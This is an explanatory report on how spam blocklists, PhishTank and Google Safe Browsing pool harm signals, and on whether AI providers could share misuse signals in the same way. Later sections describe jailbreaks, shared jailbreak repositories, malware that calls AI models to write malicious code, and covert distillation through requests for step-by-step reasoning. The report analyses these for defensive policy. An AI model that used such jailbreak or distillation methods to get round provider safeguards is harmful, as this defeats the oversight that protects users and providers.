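# Shared Harm-Signal Services as a Model for AI Providers: Safe Browsing, PhishTank and Spam Blocklists

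## How web and email companies came to share lists of harmful sites and senders

A shared harm-signal service lets several organisations pool and use information about harmful sites, senders, files or accounts. Email and web companies have run such services since the late 1990s. When a mail server refuses a message because of the sender's address, or a browser covers a page with a warning, it is often acting on information that another organisation collected. AI providers face a related problem because people use their models for fraud, hacking and other serious harm, against the providers' rules. This raises the question of whether AI providers could pool their warnings in the same way.

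These services share signals. A signal is a piece of information that suggests harm, such as a web address, a file fingerprint, an account identifier or a pattern of behaviour. Most of the older services gather their signals into a blocklist, a list of items that its users may block, filter or warn about. Adding an item to the list is called listing, and removing it is called delisting.

### The common cycle

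The services differ considerably in what they list and who runs them, but they all follow the same steps. A report may come from a person who received a suspicious email, from a company's own scanning software, or from a spam trap, which is an unused email address that should receive no mail. An employee then investigates the report, volunteers vote on it, or a program tests it. If the item looks harmful, the list-keeper adds it to the list and distributes the list, either as a downloadable file or as a service that recipients query one item at a time. The recipient, typically a mail provider or a browser maker, compares the list with what its users receive or visit and acts on a match.

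In the last step, the listed party may object. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explains how a system administrator can get a mail server removed from the organisation's main blocklist. The administrator reads the listing to identify the problem, fixes it permanently, and explains the fix to the internet provider, which then sends Spamhaus the removal request. Objecting and repairing go together because the listed party is often a victim too. Google notifies website owners when attackers have compromised their sites and helps them find the fault.

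### Spam blocklists

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) that had sent them spam or done other things they found objectionable. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), word spread quickly, and they began supplying the list as a feed for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. A network that took the feed dropped everything from a listed address, web traffic as well as mail. The list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List, or RBL, and later moved to an organisation called Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

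Most network managers did not want to drop all traffic from a listed address. Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, didn't like it either, and in October 1997 he converted the router file into a form that mail servers could look up through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. Vixie (2008) recalled in *History Question* that the mail server needed only four lines of new rules to use it. Networks could then refuse mail from a listed address and let its other traffic through. A blocklist of mail senders that mail servers query through DNS is called a DNSBL.

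A mail server checks a DNSBL with an ordinary DNS lookup. When a machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the DNSBL's domain name to the end, and looks up the result as if it were the name of a website. The sender is on the list only if that name exists. In that case, the lookup usually returns a dummy address, 127.0.0.2, and a text record under the same name can give the reason for the listing. Mail servers were already making DNS lookups all day and storing recent answers, so the new check added very little work.

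The RBL was soon strong enough to trouble large companies. In June 1998, Vixie (1998) told other network operators in *RBL Update* that he had "blackholed microsoft (for the second time now)". The block lasted three and a half days, and Microsoft first responded by moving its mail relays to different addresses. According to *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), the first list worked so well against senders at fixed addresses that abusers turned to other people's unsecured mail servers and to faulty web forms. Others then built new lists to catch those tactics, and by 2012 more than 700 public DNSBLs of very uneven quality were in operation.

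The best known today is Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in London in 1998. It is a non-profit, now based in Andorra, and says it protects 4.5 billion users. It keeps several lists because there are different reasons to distrust a sender. The dates and contents below come from Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*.

| List | Since | What Spamhaus puts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 2001 | IP addresses that its investigators have examined by hand |
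| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | 2004 | IP addresses of machines that show signs of infection or outside control |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | 2007 | IP addresses that should not send unauthenticated mail, such as home connections |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | 2009 | IP addresses that automated systems have observed sending spam |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | 2010 | Domain names |

The Policy Blocklist is unusual because it can include a home internet connection whose owner has never done anything wrong. Ordinary households send their mail through a provider's server and have no need to deliver it directly. A recipient has to know which list it is reading, because "listed" can describe either a spammer whom an investigator has traced or a family with a broadband line.

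### PhishTank

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages and websites to obtain people's passwords, account details and other personal information. In the mid-2000s, banks and security companies mostly kept their own records of phishing sites. In October 2006, OpenDNS, a San Francisco company that handled DNS lookups for its customers, launched PhishTank, a public database that any registered user could contribute to. David Ulevitch, the company's chief executive, told eWEEK that security firms such as Symantec and McAfee collected phishing data "and never share it". OpenDNS gave the data away and, according to Virus Bulletin's *Web community fights phishing* (2006), also planned to use it to keep its own customers off dangerous sites.

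A PhishTank member submits the address of a suspected phishing site, and other members look at the site and vote on whether it is one. PhishTank's *FAQ* says a verdict always takes more than one vote, with the exact number depending on the voters' records. Developers can get the confirmed addresses through a free programming interface and build them into their own products. Cisco's security research group, Talos, now operates the site and says it keeps it open because "phishing data is not a place to be competitive". By contrast, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, distributed the reports it collected only to paying members.

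An open service like PhishTank may have thousands of members and still depend on a few dozen. Moore (2008), in *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?*, studied 176,366 phishing addresses that PhishTank received between February and September 2007. Two anti-phishing organisations had supplied about 125,000 of them from their own unverified feeds, and a panel of 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes. On one day in April 2026, thirteen of the fifteen newest reports on PhishTank's front page came from a single member, and all thirteen were for imitations of Allegro, a Polish shopping site.

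### Google Safe Browsing

Google Safe Browsing began as a Firefox add-on meant to protect users from phishing sites. *New Firefox extensions* (Murphy, 2005) announced a test release on 14 December 2005. Google gave the code to the Mozilla Foundation, the maker of Firefox, and it went into the browser's main development code on 7 March 2006, according to Mozilla's *Security/Safe Browsing*. In 2007 Google opened a public interface that let other developers check addresses against its lists. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's Safari all use the service today. They compare web addresses with the lists using hash prefixes, the first few bytes of a fingerprint computed from each address.

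Google reports that Safe Browsing now helps protect over five billion devices every day. Many people own more than one device, so this is not a count of people. No other service described here comes close to Safe Browsing's position in the browser market. Google also uses the lists outside browsers, to put warnings in search results, mark dangerous links in Gmail and keep its advertisements from promoting harmful pages.

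The lists have also come to cover more kinds of harm. Google started with phishing in 2005, added malware in 2006, and in 2014 added "unwanted software", such as a program that poses as a useful download and then changes the browser's home page. Spamhaus also expanded, from spam to phishing, malware and ransomware. Both already had recipients and a way to deliver the lists to them, so each new category took little extra work to add.

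### Listing and blocking are separate decisions

A blocklist has no effect until somebody uses it. Lewis and Sergeant, in their guidance for people who run DNSBLs and administrators who consult them, write that an operator who publishes a list is "expressing an opinion." They hold that an administrator who uses the list to filter mail remains responsible for the mail the server rejects.

Recipients act on listings in different ways. Spamhaus tells its users that a mail administrator can reject a message from a listed sender, or accept it and tag it for further filtering. Many spam filters combine a listing with other evidence to score the message. Cisco runs PhishTank but does not automatically block the sites that PhishTank's members have confirmed as phishing. According to PhishTank, Cisco's Talos group draws on hundreds of sources, including the members' verdict. Mozilla can use a hidden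 Firefox setting to exempt particular sites from Safe Browsing checks as a temporary fix.

In Chrome, Google both keeps the list and decides what the browser does with it, but it can still vary how strongly it responds. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Chrome moved to two levels of warning in October 2026, with a pop-up for suspicious sites and a full-screen page for dangerous ones. Google uses the softer warning when it has less confidence in its verdict, according to *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026).

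Mail providers can also misapply an accurate list. Spamhaus (2024) complained that some were applying its lists to outgoing mail from their own customers. Spamhaus designed the Policy and Exploits lists for servers that receive mail from strangers. A provider that checks its own customers against the Policy Blocklist will refuse mail from people simply because they use a home internet connection.

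However, "opinion" understates the effect of a listing, which machines act on thousands of times an hour without anyone checking. Lewis and Sergeant themselves note that tens of thousands of sites may use a popular DNSBL and that few of them monitor it well. At least one list-keeper has listed every address on the internet, which can make every server relying on the list reject all its mail. The sender also does not see the listing and the rejection as separate decisions. In 2018 the email blog Word to the Wise reproduced a Microsoft rejection notice that included the words "blocked using Spamhaus" and directed the sender to a Spamhaus page to request removal, so a complaint about Microsoft's refusal would go to Spamhaus. A service for AI providers would also need this formal division of responsibility, but it protects a listed party only as far as recipients exercise their own judgement.

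### False positives, precision and base rates

A false positive is a harmless item or person wrongly flagged as harmful. Moore found 39 false positives in PhishTank, all legitimate websites that voters had at some point classified as phishing. Thirty belonged to real banks, and another was eBay's main address. PhishTank later reversed all 39 classifications, but a browser or mail filter that acted on them before then would have cut customers off from their own bank.

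Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If a list has 1,000 entries and 990 of them are phishing sites, its precision is 99%. Precision does not measure how many phishing sites the list has missed, so a short, cautious list can have high precision and still be of little use.

The base rate is how common the harmful thing is among everything checked, and it affects precision more than most people expect. Consider a hypothetical test that catches 99% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 97% of the PhishTank submissions in Moore's data were valid, so out of 100,000 such submissions the test would flag 96,030 phishing pages and 30 harmless ones, and almost every flag would be right. If the same test checked a million pages from ordinary browsing, and one in 10,000 was a phishing page, it would catch 99 of the 100 phishing pages but also flag 9,999 harmless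 ones. Its precision would fall to just under 1%.

### What AI providers do on their own

AI providers already carry out most of the cycle, but each does so largely on its own. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for misuse in conversations and account behaviour, ban the accounts they judge responsible, and publish threat reports about some cases. A ban at one company does not bind the others, so the same person can open an account with a competitor, whose staff may have to discover the misuse from the beginning. A campaign spread over several models may also look harmless to each provider, because each sees only part of it. These gaps are the main reason for discussing a shared service, and six large developers have already agreed to exchange some information on threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. Something like Safe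 Browsing would be a large step beyond that. Anyone can open a reported web page and see whether it imitates a bank, whereas the evidence against an AI account usually lies in private conversations that only one provider holds. The great majority of accounts are also presumably harmless, so the arithmetic of the million web pages applies, and a false positive here can lock a person out of several providers at once.

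## Estimating what is lost when providers do not share

A provider gains from another organisation's list only when the list contains something harmful that the provider has missed or would have found later. The gain depends on how much harm the site, sender or account does in the meantime. In 2008, Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, measured these things for phishing websites, at a time when rival security companies were not sharing their lists with each other.

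### Two companies with separate lists

Banks often hire "take-down" companies to find phishing sites that imitate them and ask the hosting firm or domain registrar to shut the sites down. The companies believed they got sites removed within hours, but the sites Moore and Clayton monitored lasted for days on average. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, gives their explanation. Several companies were sending their lists of sites to the researchers but not to each other. If company A found a site that imitated one of company B's clients, A had no contract to remove it and B did not know it existed.

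In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) examined six months of phishing-site lists from several sources, including two rival take-down companies. They monitored the sites that imitated each company's clients until the sites disappeared. Sites stayed up about five days longer when the company contracted to remove them never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. *The Phish Market Protocol*, by Moran and Moore, reports that up to 40% of the sites were known to someone else but not to the contracted company, which found another 29% only after others had.

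For some banks the gap was even larger. In *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?*, Clayton and Moore (2008) described 2,368 phishing sites that imitated one client of company A. Company A never found 1,215 of them, and those lasted 254 hours on average, compared with 21 hours for the sites that only A knew about.

Company B missed a far smaller share. Moore's doctoral dissertation, *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (2008), analysed a shorter period, the last three months of 2007, in which A missed 31% of the 7,106 sites that imitated its clients and B missed 5% of 2,178. B may have been better at finding sites, but it also had an easier job, because many of its clients were small banks and credit unions that criminals seldom imitated. Among A's clients with ten or fewer phishing sites, about 75% of the sites were known only to A. Among clients with more than 1,000, that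 share fell to around 30%, and outside sources were first or alone in finding most of the rest. A company with large, popular targets therefore has much more to gain from pooling than one with small targets.

These comparisons alone do not prove that sharing would have brought the missed sites down sooner. Company A might have missed sites that were also harder to remove, for example because their hosting firms ignored complaints. Two other findings make that explanation less likely. The first comes from a company whose brand the phishers imitated, and covers sites that were all on free web hosting. Sites the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and sites it did not know about lasted 114.7 hours.

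The other finding concerns a criminal gang known as "rock-phish", which put fake pages for up to 25 banks behind each of its domains. Companies A and B tracked the gang continuously but worked to remove its domains only when their own clients were among the targets. Domains launched on days when the gang was attacking neither company's clients lasted 141 hours on average, compared with 41 hours on days when it was attacking clients of both. The gang attacked neither company's clients for most of December, so holidays may explain some of the difference, but a gap of four days is hard to explain unless the companies' efforts mattered.

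### How the study put a price on the delay

Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They first estimated how many people fell for a typical phishing site. Many criminals hosted their pages on hijacked web servers that published visitor statistics, and for about 30 sites they could see how many visitors reached the "thank you" page shown after someone submits personal details. They also recovered files of submitted details from some sites. After discounting entries with names like "Die Spammer", they judged that 200 of the 414 entries were genuine.

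From this they assumed that a site caught 8.5 people before anyone detected it and another 8.5 for every 24 hours it stayed up:

victims per site = 8.5 + 8.5 × (lifetime in hours ÷ 24)

They multiplied the result by the number of sites and by $572, the analyst firm Gartner's estimate of the average cost of identity theft per victim. Moore's dissertation applies this calculation to company A's clients in the last quarter of 2007. The 7,106 sites lasted 57.4 hours on average, which gives about 29 victims each and a total exposure of $117 million. Moore then calculated how much of that came from the extra hours sites stayed up because A did not know about them.

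| Sites imitating A's clients | Number | Extra hours per site | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never found them | 2,219 | 98.3 | $44 million |
| A found them after others did | 2,225 | 40.9 | $18 million |

By this estimate, $62 million of the $117 million was due to not sharing. For B's clients, it was $799,000 of $20 million.

The six-month data produced a similar split. Clayton and Moore put the cost of not sharing at $163 million for A's banks and $3.5 million for B's. Doubling the sum gives about $333 million a year, close to the published $326 million, and A's banks account for about 98% of it. The researchers noted that other take-down companies also had gaps, so the total for the industry would be higher. However, an industry made up of companies like B would have had little to gain from sharing.

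The dollar figure is very rough. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes its method as "the product of several fuzzy estimates". The estimated number of victims also varies between accounts. *Phishing and the economics of e-crime* (Moore, 2007), a magazine article, reported that a site fooled around 20 people a day, more than twice the rate in the formula, perhaps because that count still included the fake entries. The same article put the yearly cost of ordinary phishing at $160 million. Seven months later the estimate was $460 million, mainly because the researchers had learned from other lists that PhishTank, their original source, contained only 34.9% of the sites.

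The formula also assumes that a site catches people at the same rate for as long as it is up. If criminals stopped sending emails after the first day, the later days would add much less harm. The researchers later studied the spam and found that campaigns persisted, which made them "more confident of this measure of harm", according to a passage that Threatpost reproduced.

Money at risk is also different from money stolen, since a criminal who has a password may fail to use it and a bank may stop the transfer. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers urge anti-phishing companies to share data* (2008) did not make this distinction when it reported that sharing could avoid losses of $326 million a year. The measured lifetimes are much better evidence than the dollar figure, and are enough to show that company A's clients would have benefited from company B's list.

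### Why the companies refused

Moore and Clayton proposed that the take-down companies share their unverified lists with their competitors. Each company would pick out the addresses of sites that imitated its own clients, check them and get the sites removed. Checking and removal are the expensive parts, and each company would continue to do them only for paying clients.

The companies accepted that this would speed up removal, but they did not want to give their lists away. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, commented on the researchers' blog post that the plan would make protection worse. Finding phishing sites quickly takes technology, staff and expertise. If the strongest companies had to give the results to "their feebler competitors", he argued, they would move their money into other products and leave the banks with the least competent suppliers. This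 is free-riding, in which a company uses what others find and stops looking for itself.

Companies also feared that competitors would use the lists to poach their clients, and that a shared list would make it easier for new firms to enter the business. A commenter from PhishLabs, another security company, said that take-down companies often got their spam data from internet providers under contracts that forbade them to pass it on.

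The researchers thought free-riding was a real but limited risk. Moore argued that a take-down company would still have to look for sites that imitated its own clients, and that passing on the others it found would cost very little. PhishTank and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) were also finding many sites without the take-down companies' help. In *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore partly accepted the concern and suggested a members-only club in which companies that received more than they gave would pay a finder's fee. He later worked with Tal Moran to design a cryptographic method that let a company buy only the addresses it lacked, without revealing which banks it worked for. The method added an average of five seconds per address, so the need to keep clients secret was no longer a technical reason to refuse to share.

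Olson's argument is strongest against compulsory sharing without payment and less convincing against a paid exchange, which would reward the companies that find the most. It also explains why company B, whose list was already nearly complete, had little reason to join on equal terms.

Moore and Clayton's main precedent was the antivirus industry, whose companies had shared virus samples since the early 1990s. According to Moore's dissertation, the companies at first hoarded samples and competed over whose product recognised the most viruses. Trade magazines ran head-to-head tests, but the results depended heavily on who had supplied the test viruses, so the companies began exchanging some of their samples. Sharing later became the norm, and companies considered it very bad manners to withhold a sample. Each company still wrote its own detection rules and competed on price and support. The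 exchange was limited to members, and newcomers sometimes complained that they could not join.

Olson rejected the comparison with antivirus, but Moore thought that take-down companies should find it easier to start sharing than antivirus companies had. Antivirus companies sell to millions of people with little individual influence, whereas a few large banks paid for most take-down work and could insist on sharing. By 2009 that had not happened. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reported that he had tried to persuade the companies and failed. Some data pooling did develop around the APWG. PortSwigger's *Can threat data exchanges offer a vaccine for cyber-attacks?* reported that the security firm Group-IB joined the APWG's eCrime Exchange during the Covid-19 pandemic and gained access to phishing addresses and other data.

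AI providers have no obvious equivalent of the banks, which paid for take-downs and also bore much of the damage when a site stayed up. When a scammer uses a chatbot to cheat someone, the victim usually has no contract with the company that runs the chatbot, and so has no means of pressing that company to share.

### What low overlap between lists can mean

Later researchers compared the lists that security companies sell as "threat intelligence", which contain indicators such as the IP addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that attackers have used. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a range of public and commercial sources and found that most had little in common. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading commercial vendors and four large open lists, and found almost no overlap between the vendors or between either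 vendor and the open lists.

Vendors' lists may differ because every vendor misses most of what is happening, in which case pooling would be very valuable. They may also differ because they cover different things. One vendor may have customers in Europe and another in Asia, or one may list every suspicious address while the other lists only those it has tied to a known group. In the phishing data, each take-down company looked mainly for sites that imitated its own clients. Comparing the complete lists would have exaggerated the gaps, so Moore counted only the sites that each company had a contract to remove.

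Bouwman and colleagues made a similar adjustment by looking at 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track. Even for these, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%, so differences in which attackers the vendors tracked cannot explain the low overlap. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other.

The result also depends on what is counted. A comparison of attackers' names would have shown complete overlap for those 22. The vendors knew the same groups but had seen different traces of them. Similarly, two AI providers might ban the same person under different email addresses and payment cards, and a comparison of account details would then find no overlap.

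### Estimating what nobody has found

Researchers can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how much is missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. According to Moore's dissertation, Weaver and Collins had already applied the method to two phishing lists.

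Consider an invented example in which AI provider A flags 400 malicious actors and provider B flags 300, with 60 on both lists. Provider A has caught 60 of B's 300, or 20%. If A catches 20% of all malicious actors, then its 400 must be 20% of the total:

400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

The two providers have found 640 different actors between them (400 + 300 − 60), which leaves 1,360 that neither has seen.

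If the providers pooled their flags, Provider A would learn of the 240 actors that only B had flagged, and B would learn of the 340 that only A had flagged. Pooling would not reveal the 1,360 that neither has seen, so they should not be counted in the value of sharing. That number shows how many more actors better detection could find.

The rock-phish data allow a partial check of the method. Company A knew of 1,818 of the gang's domains and Company B knew of 2,072, with 1,480 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 2,545, which is 135 more than the 2,410 domains the two companies had found between them. Moore's other sources contained 36 domains that neither company had. This confirms that the companies had missed some domains, as the formula implied, but the true number is unknown.

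The method works only if being on one list does not change an actor's chance of being on the other. In practice, the same careless people tend to get caught everywhere. Suppose the 2,000 actors in the example are 500 careless ones and 1,500 careful ones. Provider A catches 300 of the careless and 100 of the careful, and B catches 240 and 60. The lists still have 400 and 300 names, but about 148 names would now be on both, nearly all of them careless actors. The formula would then give a total of about 811, and most of the careful actors would be missing from the estimate. Informal tips between the providers would also lower the estimate, because they put more of the same names on both lists.

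Other errors make the estimate too high. If one provider mostly sees scammers and the other mostly sees hackers, few names will match and the estimated total will be too large. Matches are also lost when the providers fail to recognise that two accounts belong to one person. If they matched only 30 of the 60 shared actors in the first example, the estimate would double to 4,000. False positives also inflate it. If a quarter of the flags on each list were wrong, and none of the wrong ones matched, the correct calculation would be 300 × 225 ÷ 60, or 1,125 actors instead of 2,000.

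When two lists overlap very little, a few missed matches can greatly change the estimated total. Two lists of 1,000 items with 30 in common give an estimate of more than 33,000. Finding another 30 matches would halve the estimate. The method is therefore more useful as a rough warning that much remains undetected than as a count.

### What is known about AI misuse

The public evidence that AI misuse crosses company boundaries comes from individual cases. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that Chinese-speaking users it had banned had written phishing messages with ChatGPT and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It also described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. In February 2026 it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign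 against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Google described a more direct case that month. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking assistant, advertised it as a custom-built AI, but it ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's Gemini. A single service was therefore passing its customers' requests to several companies.

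Other reports show that banning one account may achieve little. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude for training their own models. When Anthropic banned an account, the networks that supplied the access replaced it with another. A year earlier, Microsoft had described a group it calls Storm-2139, which broke into customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own, and resold the access. The account details belonged to the victims, so sharing them as signs of a malicious user would have led other providers to suspect the wrong people.

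These six cases cannot show how common the problem is, especially since the companies chose which ones to publish. No public study has measured how much the providers' lists of banned actors overlap. A shared service also might not have helped in some of the cases. DeepSeek is outside the Frontier Model Forum, and people can download its models and run them on their own machines, where no provider sees what they do.

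AI providers could measure the benefit of sharing much as Moore and Clayton did. A researcher with access to two providers' records would look for actors banned by one among the other's users, and record how long they remained active there and what they did. The researcher would need a reliable way to match people across accounts, and would also have to check a sample of the bans for mistakes. If most banned actors never appeared at the second provider, or if it caught them within hours, sharing would add little. If they remained active there for weeks, the providers would have evidence for sharing similar to the five extra days that supported sharing phishing lists.

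## Choosing which AI misuse signals to share

An AI provider that bans a user for planning a fraud may have weeks of conversations, a few account details and an analyst's opinion of what the user intended. Anyone can open a phishing page, but a second provider cannot read those conversations, so it cannot easily tell a well-founded ban from a mistake.

The first provider therefore has to choose which parts of its evidence to share. Ideally, a signal would rarely match innocent people, stay useful long enough to act on, reveal little about people's private lives, and be something the recipient can check. The table compares seven candidates. Its estimates of how long each signal stays useful are rough, because they are based on reported cases and experience with the older services.

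| Signal | How specific is it? | How soon does it go stale? | Can a recipient check it? | What does it reveal about a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and IP addresses used in attacks | High for a domain set up for fraud, low for an IP address that many people share | Days or weeks | Usually, while the site or machine is active | Little for a domain; an IP address can point to a household |
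| Payment and account identifiers | High for one account, but its owner may be a victim | Hours, if the user has spares | It can find a match but not judge the original ban | A great deal, often a name or phone number |
| File fingerprints | Very high | Quickly for malware, very slowly for abuse images | Only with a copy of the file | Little, unless the file is a private document |
| Exact or hashed prompts | High for long, unusual text, low for common requests | As soon as the wording changes | Partly for the full text, not for a hash alone | Anything the user typed; much less for a hash |
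| Behaviour patterns | Low to moderate | Weeks or months | Yes, by searching its own logs | Little, unless tied to an account |
| Safeguard weaknesses | High for the flaw, but they do not identify who uses it | When the developer fixes the flaw | Yes, by testing its own model | Almost nothing |
| Written case reports | High if detailed | Slowly, though the account details in them date faster | Partly | Whatever the author leaves in |

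### How the signals would work in practice

An AI provider can come across attack infrastructure, such as the address of a fake bank page whose code a user asks a chatbot to fix. The provider can send that address to Safe Browsing or another existing list, whose operators already know how to check it. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists exchanges for related kinds of data, including Domain Trust, which has helped domain registries and hosting companies share malicious domains since 2020, and the Beacon Network, which has flagged cryptocurrency wallets since 2025. A new service for AI providers would add little by duplicating these. A user's IP address is a weaker signal, because thousands of mobile network customers can share one.

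Email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards come closest to solving the problem of banned users moving to a competitor, but they are also the signals most likely to hurt the wrong person, such as a customer whose account Storm-2139 had stolen. Identifiers go out of date quickly when people expect to lose them. OpenAI has observed that large scam centres often respond to disruption by changing some of their behaviour and starting again. A list of old account details will therefore catch careless users more often than careful ones. Even from a correct match, the second provider learns only that another company banned the account, and hashing the identifier before sending it does not change that.

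A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, identifies a file exactly. But changing one byte of the file changes the whole hash, so a criminal can avoid a match by slightly altering a piece of malware. Fingerprints work best when the file itself is illegal and people keep circulating it, as with images of child sexual abuse.

Prompts are even harder to match, because people rarely type the same thing twice. If a scammer asks for a love letter to Anna and then one to Maria, the two requests have unrelated hashes. Another provider could search for similar requests if it had the full text, but it would also receive whatever else the user had typed, which might include details about the victims.

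Exact matching could still work for prompts that a program sends. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to a US House subcommittee, describes malware developed in autumn 2025 that called general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions on demand. If such malware contains a fixed prompt, every infected machine may send the same text. A hash of that text would be very specific and would reveal almost nothing about the people whose machines were infected.

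A behaviour pattern is harder to replace than an email address, but it is often ambiguous. One example is distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers call it adversarial when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), covert distillers may ask a model to show its step-by-step reasoning on hard science problems, correct a piece of reasoning, or explain how it graded another model's answer. The Forum acknowledges that each method also has benign uses, and a student or researcher might well make any of these requests.

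The evidence is stronger when many accounts act together. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, described the three Chinese companies' distillation of Claude in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said their roughly 24,000 accounts carried out over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach. A provider therefore cannot recognise the campaign from a description of how one account behaves, and has to see that the accounts belong together.

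A safeguard weakness is a flaw in a model's defences. One example is a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. The recipient can test the jailbreak on its own model, much as a PhishTank member opens a suspected page, and nobody has to send information about a user. Fixing the flaw also stops other people from using the same jailbreak. However, the fix does not help the recipient find people who have already used it, and a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers if it leaked.

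Written case reports can supply the context that the other signals lack. An analyst can explain why the evidence points to fraud, how confident the company is, and which account details belong to victims. But somebody at the receiving company has to read each report, so this method cannot cover tens of thousands of accounts.

Most of these signals are more useful as leads for an investigation than as entries on a blocklist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later sent further signals to other companies and the authorities. A company that receives such a lead can look for evidence in its own records instead of banning anyone based only on another company's report.

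### What AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

The main exchange between AI developers is a voluntary agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

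- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about possible threat actors, their methods and technical indicators.
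- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities of the models themselves that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

The "threats" category covers only attacks on AI models, but much AI misuse comes from people who use a model through an ordinary account to harm someone else. The Forum also intends the agreement for major risks to national security and public safety. A romance scammer's account does not clearly fit any of the three categories, and neither does most everyday fraud.

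Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives nine:

- threat detection and security
- safe development of models
- incident response
- model evaluations
- safeguards
- safety research
- safety guidance
- monitoring and detection systems
- vulnerability assessments

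The Forum limits all nine to safety and security, so a member should not use a competitor's report to make its own model more capable in general. The list does not explicitly include suspending users, although better monitoring would presumably lead to that.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

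Most of these examples concern weaknesses in the models' defences, which recipients can test for themselves without learning anything about a user. The agreement also allows members to share information about threat actors, but neither account describes one member's warning helping another find someone the first had banned. That help would be the main benefit of a service modelled on blocklists.

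Neither account gives any counts. The Forum has not disclosed how many items members have shared, how many came from each company, or how often a recipient acted on one. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of how members were using the agreement "unclear". The later updates gave examples of what members share, but not enough information to judge how much members gain from sharing.

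The Forum also keeps voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government body after a serious event. Incident reports are normally required by law and go only from the company to the government, whereas members share information with each other continuously. The Forum warns that if sharing something could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies would share less information, especially early warnings and accounts of near misses. That concern is reasonable, but the separation also means that no authority routinely sees what members exchange, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of whether the arrangement works.

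In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum planned a pilot in which companies outside its membership would share information, starting with other frontier AI developers, and it was still working on this in May. The Forum's *Publications* listed no further update on information sharing as of September, and the Forum does not appear to have announced that the pilot has begun. The pilot matters because some large developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, are not members. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry.

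### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Two days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wrote that the companies had announced the arrangement and that they planned both to detect Chinese efforts and to report on them publicly.

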